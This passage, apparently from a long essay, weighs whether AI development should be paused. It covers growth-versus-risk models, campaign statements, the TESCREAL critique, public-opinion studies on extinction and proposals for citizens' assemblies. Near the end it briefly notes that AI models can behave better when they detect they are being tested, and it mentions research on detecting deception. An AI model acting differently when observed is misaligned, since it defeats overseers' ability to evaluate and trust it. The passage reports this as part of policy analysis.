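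This is compatible with Bostrom's result. A government can hire safety researchers and inspect laboratories without delaying the cures, but if it pauses AI, people the cures would have saved may die waiting. Someone who cares only about the living can therefore favor spending hundreds of billions of dollars on safety and still oppose a long pause. That position is harder to hold if safety work also needs time, as Carlsmith believes it does.

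The economist Charles Jones models the choice between growth and survival more directly in a 2024 paper on what he calls the AI dilemma. He assumes that AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance of extinction for every year people use it. They can stop at any time and keep the wealth they have gained. Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption, because ten is the ratio of the growth to the risk. Jones starts from an estimate that a year of life in the United States today is worth about six times a year's consumption.

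The answer depends on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth declines. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, the value of a year of life rises slowly from six to ten times consumption. People should then use AI for 40 years, by which time they are 55 times richer and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If the benefit declines somewhat faster, they should stop after about four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a total risk of about 4 percent. The first case allows about eight times as much risk as the second, and few people could tell by introspection which describes them better.

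People should tolerate far more risk if AI also lowers death rates, as Bostrom notes in his summary of Jones's work. This is because a tenth extra healthy decade may be worth nearly as much as the first, while a tenth car adds little to a rich person's life. Medicine therefore gives accelerationists a better argument than economic growth does when their audience counts only people alive today. The models are less informative about a temporary pause, because the simple version assumes that the yearly risk never falls and that people learn nothing by waiting. Later work by other researchers includes safety progress.

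In a 2025 paper, Jones asked how much to spend on lowering the risk from AI. He pointed out that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States gave up about 4 percent of its yearly output in response to a risk of death of around 0.3 percent. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. Under most of the assumptions he tried, it was worth spending at least 1 percent of national output a year to reduce the danger, even without counting future generations.

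### Disagreements about people and disagreements about odds

Bostrom's two papers differ mainly over who counts. During a delay, people alive now face death from ordinary causes, at about 0.76 percent a year worldwide, while humanity as a whole faces only the other dangers that might destroy it, which are much smaller on most estimates. Another researcher's model, which Bostrom summarizes, counts only humanity's survival and recommends waiting until the yearly improvement in safety is no larger than that background danger. If the background danger is 0.1 percent a year, as in the earlier estimate of state risk, safety work would have to add about 0.08 percentage points a year to justify delay. That is far more than one chance in 160 million, because Δ is the net effect of a pause after subtracting the other dangers it prolongs. But it is only about a ninth of the 0.75 points needed to justify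 delay when only people alive now count.

If two people agree that a pause would add a net 0.3 points of safety a year but disagree about whether to pause, their disagreement may be purely moral. More evidence about AI won't resolve it unless the evidence changes their estimate. They could discuss how much they care about the next generation, or whether an 80-year-old's claim to treatment is stronger than an unborn child's claim to exist.

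Most public disputes about the pace of AI are instead about how large the risks are and how much a pause would reduce them. Barnett says that the risk of extinction from AI is very low and that delay would barely reduce it. If he is right, people alive today should reject a long pause. A pause advocate who expects each year of delay to cut the risk by three percentage points disagrees with him about the facts, whatever either of them thinks about future generations. Christiano's case for pausing work on algorithms also depends on facts about risk. He tells Patel that China could otherwise steal a superintelligence during its development, and that American companies would then be unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. Someone could reject this argument by showing that the companies' security is good enough, or that a pause would not improve it in time.

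A pause can't remove more risk than there is, so estimates of the total danger limit these disagreements. A person who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1 percent can't justify the two-year pause by its benefits to the living, since removing the whole risk would save 82 million lives and the pause would lose 124 million. Irving puts the chance at about 50 percent, so on that estimate the pause would have to remove only about 3 percent of the danger to make up for those lives.

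## What the appeal does to public argument

People can argue about how dangerous AI is and how much a pause would help without mentioning the far future. Critics of longtermism sometimes write as if calculations involving 10⁵² lives were driving the public debate. Whether such calculations distort it depends partly on how often people use them outside philosophy papers.

### What the campaigners say

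Six well-known texts give a rough idea, and four of them call for AI development to stop or slow down. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, calls for a six-month halt. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. PauseAI (2024) describes its proposed treaty in more detail, including an international agency that would have to approve large training runs. Amodei's September 2026 essay proposes pacing.

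The other two are accelerationist. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) argues that technology is the only lasting source of growth and that nearly everything good depends on growth. Two writers who call themselves Beff Jezos and bayeslord wrote *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the founding text that appeals to the "will of the universe".

| Text | Value of a cosmic future | Survival of people now alive | Nearer harms and benefits |
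|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, pause letter | Not mentioned | AI minds that might replace people; loss of control of civilization | Propaganda, lost jobs, damage to democracy |
| Future of Life Institute, superintelligence statement | Not mentioned | Possible human extinction | Lost freedoms, economic obsolescence, national security; better health and prosperity |
| PauseAI | Not mentioned | AI that may never be controllable | Democratic control, copyright, inequality |
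| Amodei | Not among his reasons for slowing down | Loss of control, bioterrorism; cures for most major diseases | Cyberattacks, economic disruption; faster growth |
| Andreessen | Life "in the stars", 50 billion people or more | Deaths that AI could have prevented | Higher wages, cheaper goods, plentiful energy |
| *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* | Intelligence spreading beyond the solar system | Not mentioned | Freer markets, faster technical progress |

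Only the accelerationist texts invoke the cosmos, and of these only the e/acc notes base their argument on it. Andreessen looks forward to settling other planets, but he objects to slowing AI down on the grounds that any deceleration "will cost lives", and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

Six texts are not a representative sample, and an organization that wants many signatures may leave out its more unusual reasons. The pause letter's first footnote cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *Life 3.0*, a book by the institute's president, Max Tegmark, that has a chapter on the next billion years and beyond. The word "extinction" is also ambiguous, since someone may fear it for the sake of eight billion people or of 10¹⁶. But the campaigns do not need their supporters to settle this. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence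 Ban* (2025) lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon among those behind the superintelligence statement, and they probably do not all agree on the value of simulated minds.

People can sign a letter without accepting all its reasons, as the Future of Life Institute acknowledged in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). For *Why They're Worried* (2023), two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, including the first hundred signatories whose addresses they could find and nearly all the early ones connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories.

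Almost none of the interviewees had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warn about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, disagreed with almost every line but valued the letter as the first public statement from many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Most interviewees brought up lost jobs, and others talked about misinformation, fraud and the growing power of a few companies. A few shared the letter's concern about extinction, including the programming researcher James Koppel, who thought nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity.

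The sample is small and self-selected, and the students wrote the paper for a course, so we can't infer what share of all the signatories held each view. The interviews also date from 2023, when AI was much weaker. Still, many of these people's reasons for signing would hold even if the astronomical argument were completely refuted.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Critics often complain that warnings of extinction distract people from harms AI is already doing, such as biased hiring and lending decisions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. The participants were from the United States and the United Kingdom, according to DIZH, a research initiative of Zurich's universities. Some read news headlines that presented AI as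 a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The researchers then measured how worried participants were about different risks.

Reading headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Whatever they had read, participants were much more concerned about bias, misinformation and lost jobs than about extinction. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Gilardi says that public debate should not be "either-or". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* notes that Hoes called extinction scenarios "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results. The finding is a little more convincing because she evidently did not want to promote such warnings.

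The same essay argues that worries about AI usually reinforce each other. PauseAI's proposal, for example, recommends a ban on training AI on copyrighted material because this would help with copyright, limit inequality and delay superintelligence. A novelist and someone who fears extinction could both support the ban, though the novelist might feel used if they learned only later that it was also meant to delay superintelligence.

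The experiments are good evidence about public opinion, at least after people have read a few headlines. They are weaker evidence about legislatures and foundations, which have limited time and money even if their members can worry about both immediate harms and extinction. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI suggests that governments can deal with both. It came after months of prominent warnings about extinction, and it covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights as well as tests for dangerous capabilities, though we don't know what it would have contained without those warnings.

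The headlines in the experiments were also about catastrophe, not the value of the far future. Hearing that AI might kill everyone gives people no particular reason to care less about a biased hiring system, but hearing that 10¹⁶ lives are at stake does if they believe that we should simply add lives up, because the harm from the hiring system is then tiny by comparison. An experiment using that message would test the appeal to astronomical stakes more directly.

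### Two camps and one ideology

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that seven overlapping movements inspired the race to build artificial general intelligence. "TESCREAL" is their acronym for these movements, which include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They also argue that the movements' ideals descend from twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, people working toward a technological utopia can use it to excuse harm to people today, such as the underpaid workers who label training data. They want developers to build systems for specific purposes instead, because engineers can test whether such systems are safe.

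Torres also wrote the Truthdig article that placed e/acc very close to effective altruism. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* more bluntly describes both movements as a "thin philosophical veneer" on Silicon Valley's old impulses. The 2023 pause letter cites a paper that Gebru co-wrote on the dangers of large language models, but she and her co-authors publicly criticized the letter for dwelling on hypothetical digital minds instead of on what companies were already doing.

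The arithmetic gives the accusation some support. When V is 10¹⁶, the 124 million people who might die during a two-year pause are negligible beside a one-point change in the odds. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom wrote that from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst wars and epidemics so far were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", though he also called them tragic for the people affected. A government that adopted that perspective and ignored the tragedy could justify doing great harm.

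Most longtermists reject that conclusion. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill says that naive calculations that justify doing harm for good consequences are almost never correct in practice. This principle is sensible, but it is not part of the formula. A reader can fairly ask anyone who appeals to V which harms they would refuse to do, whatever the result of the calculation.

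James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who defend a left-wing version of transhumanism, replied to an early form of the TESCREAL argument in 2023. They compared it to a conspiracy theory that lumps together people with very different politics. They have a point, since the label covers both e/acc and its fiercest opponents, and so we can't use it to predict anyone's view of a pause. More importantly, we can't learn whether two years of safety research would lower the risk by tracing where an idea came from. The critique is strongest against a particular speaker who dismisses a present harm because the future is large. It is a poor reason to dismiss everyone who fears extinction, since many of them have never heard of most of the seven movements the label covers.

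### What people overlook about extinction

The framing also has some merit. Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would end human history. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war.

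Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a similar comparison to members of the public in Britain and the United States, with a middle catastrophe that killed 80 percent of humanity. They measured how many people thought extinction was uniquely bad, meaning that going from 80 percent dead to everyone dead was a greater loss than going from no catastrophe to 80 percent dead. In one experiment, about 23 percent of participants thought so. The share rose to about half when the researchers pointed out that survivors could recover and go on to a long future, which extinction would rule out. It was about 77 percent when they added that the future would be better than the present in every conceivable way.

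Mentioning the future can therefore change people's minds, and the two increases have different explanations. In the second version, participants learned only that dead people have no descendants and survivors might. They already knew this, but many had apparently not thought about it, so the reminder looks more like help than manipulation. The utopian version adds the premise that the future will be better in every conceivable way. Opponents would dispute this, since a future that includes factory farming on a thousand planets would not fit that description. A campaigner who describes a glorious future and then asks how bad extinction would be is using the more persuasive version without having argued for its premise.

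The death toll alone gives a poor idea of what is at stake. With 8.2 billion people alive, a catastrophe that killed 80 percent of them would kill about 6.6 billion, so extinction is only 1.25 times as bad if we count only deaths. If we also count future people, and the survivors of the smaller catastrophe would recover and have 10¹⁶ descendants, extinction is about 1.5 million times as bad. Someone who rejects the second figure may still think 1.25 is too low.

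However, people do not become longtermists as a result. *How Important Is the End of Humanity?* (Matthew Coleman, Lucius Caviola and colleagues, 2023) surveyed people in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5 percent, but thought it would have to be around 30 percent before preventing it became society's highest priority. Arguments did little to shift such judgments. This suggests that talk of extinction is unlikely to sweep every other concern aside, as some people fear and some campaigners hope.

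Advocates can also explain why an irreversible loss is special without using a large number. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist who signed the pause letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that engineers normally release something, see what goes wrong and revise it, but that with AI there may be "only one shot at getting something right". Most listeners can follow that and apply it to their own children, but they can't work out from it how much they should give up to avoid the loss.

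Another argument for the framing is that future people have no vote. Governments have tried different ways to represent them. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies on the long-term effects of their decisions. In a planning exercise in the Japanese town of Yahaba, some residents played the role of people living in 2060, and they tended to give more weight to lasting problems than those who spoke for the present. An appeal to the far future can also represent future people in a debate about AI. But future people can't correct anyone who speaks for them. Accelerationists and pause advocates both claim to speak for them, and whichever side is wrong about Δ is harming the people it wants to represent.

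### Who gets to decide

People who work on existential risk seem to have unusual priorities. When Schubert and his colleagues put their question to people recruited through effective altruism channels, a large majority thought extinction uniquely bad without prompting. That doesn't make them wrong, and they have probably thought about it for longer than others have. But in a democracy a minority has to persuade others before it acts on its priorities, and astronomical stakes can make persuasion seem dispensable.

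Suppose someone is convinced that a pause would improve the odds of a good future by one in a million. When V is 10¹⁶, that improvement outweighs the lives of everyone now alive. By this calculation, he should impose the pause even if every living person voted against it. An accelerationist convinced that a pause would lower the odds by one in a million would have the same reason to ignore a unanimous vote in favor.

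One reply is that such a person should be less sure of himself. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. If several well-meaning people can each take a step alone, it happens as soon as the most optimistic of them thinks it is a good idea. Suppose that launching a certain AI system would be a mistake, and that each of ten companies independently has a 10 percent chance of misjudging this and launching it. The chance that at least one launches is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. So even someone who cares only about V has a reason to want collective decisions, although the calculation will not always favor respecting them.

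In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore objects that most proposals about AI leave the public out. She says two widely read forecasts of a crisis over AI, one about a race to superintelligence and one about Europe falling behind, both assume that a few people will decide for everyone else. She calls "doomism" a terrible organizing principle because, she argues, people respond better to a positive story that they have helped to write.

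In the first stage of Landemore's plan, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do. Smaller groups would then discuss the results online. Finally, citizens' assemblies in many countries, whose members deliberate on behalf of the wider public, would send their conclusions to a global assembly. The plan has some precedent. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, collected principles for an AI model from about 1,000 Americans, and the resulting model was less biased in some areas than the standard one. Landemore acknowledges that the first stage could be skewed, since chatbot users don't represent humanity and the models that summarize their answers often have more extreme values than the average person.

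The following month, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay by Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, gave a different reason for an assembly. Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a problem from game theory in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Nobody prefers the hare, but a hunter who doubts the others will settle for it. In the same way, a company or country that trusted its rivals would do better by slowing down with them than by racing ahead. The rivals lack that assurance, and evaluators engaged by the companies can't fully provide it, so Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly independent of both companies and governments.

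This second argument would apply even if every chief executive cared about exactly what the public cares about. But it assumes that the companies and governments would prefer the stag. A company or government that believed it could win the race safely might prefer the hare, and no amount of assurance would then keep it cooperating.

Members of an assembly considering a two-year pause could discuss how much the living owe to people not yet born, which no expert can settle for them, but discussion would not tell them whether inspectors could catch cheats. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, when there would be little time to deliberate, and judge afterward whether they had acted legitimately.

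Assemblies on AI have already met on a small scale. In November 2025, 40 citizens in French-speaking Switzerland met in one and produced 20 proposals, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The organizers also drew on a survey of 734 residents. It is much less clear whether something similar could work for the whole world. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy pays too much attention to random selection and deliberation, and names Landemore as an example. It recommends studying the lasting publics that shape how people act together. This is a serious concern for a pause, because a treaty would need supporters long after a temporary assembly had ended.

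An assembly would also contain only living people, so it could neglect future generations as easily as a parliament does. Its members might hear from someone who speaks for those generations, as the residents of Yahaba did. The assembly could then consider the interests of people in the far future without letting 10¹⁶ hypothetical voters outvote its members.

### When the appeal replaces an argument

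The last complaint is that huge numbers hide weak claims about the world. This does happen. The e/acc notes say we need not worry about creating intelligent "zombies", which would feel nothing, because evolution and thermodynamics favor conscious minds. Nobody knows whether this is true, yet the notes, which propose to fill the universe with intelligence, spend only one sentence on it.

Leaving out astronomical stakes does not make a claim about Δ any stronger. The pause letter, the superintelligence statement and PauseAI's proposal never mention astronomical value, and none of them estimates how much a halt would reduce the risk, though PauseAI admits that a badly designed pause could backfire. Amodei says what researchers would do with an extra year or two, but he doesn't estimate how much that would reduce the risk. Koppel's 1 percent is an estimate that would justify giving up powerful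 AI, but it leaves open whether a ban would work.

A short campaign statement has no room for a model, so a missing number alone doesn't discredit it. But a speaker with an argument should be able to say, when asked, whether a pause would help by about ten percentage points, by one, or by one in a million, and why. The speaker changes the subject if he answers a doubt about Δ by saying that the future might be even bigger than the doubter thinks, or that his opponents don't care about future generations. Andreessen's talk of murder has a similar effect, though it doesn't appeal to the far future, because it turns a question about how many people a delay would kill into an accusation against anyone who asks.

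Dates also make claims easier to evaluate. A listener can't judge "AI will transform the future" or "AI will destroy us" without knowing whether the speaker means next year or next century. Amodei's warning about a takeover of the internet is alarming, but it covers only six to twelve months, so people will be able to check it by September 2027. The length of a pause matters too. The superintelligence statement sets conditions for lifting its ban but no date, and PauseAI says that if alignment is unsolvable, nobody should ever train such systems. Either position may be right, but its supporters have to justify a ban that could be permanent, and evidence that two years of research would be useful is not enough to do that.

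It can also be unclear what would change a speaker's mind. Some accelerationists treat whatever survives competition as what the universe favored, so no outcome could count against them. Some pause advocates treat a model's bad behavior as proof of danger and its good behavior as proof that it is hiding something. Their suspicion is reasonable, because models can behave better when they detect a test, but they should be able to describe a test that would satisfy them.

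A pause advocate with an actual argument might say that a two-year pause would raise the odds by one percentage point by giving researchers time to develop ways of detecting deception in AI systems. She might add that she would withdraw her support if those methods kept failing on each new model, or if trial inspections missed most hidden training runs. An accelerationist might say that the pause would lower the odds by a point because secret projects would take the lead, and that he would reconsider if inspectors reliably found them. The two could agree on a trial of the inspections without appealing to astronomical stakes.
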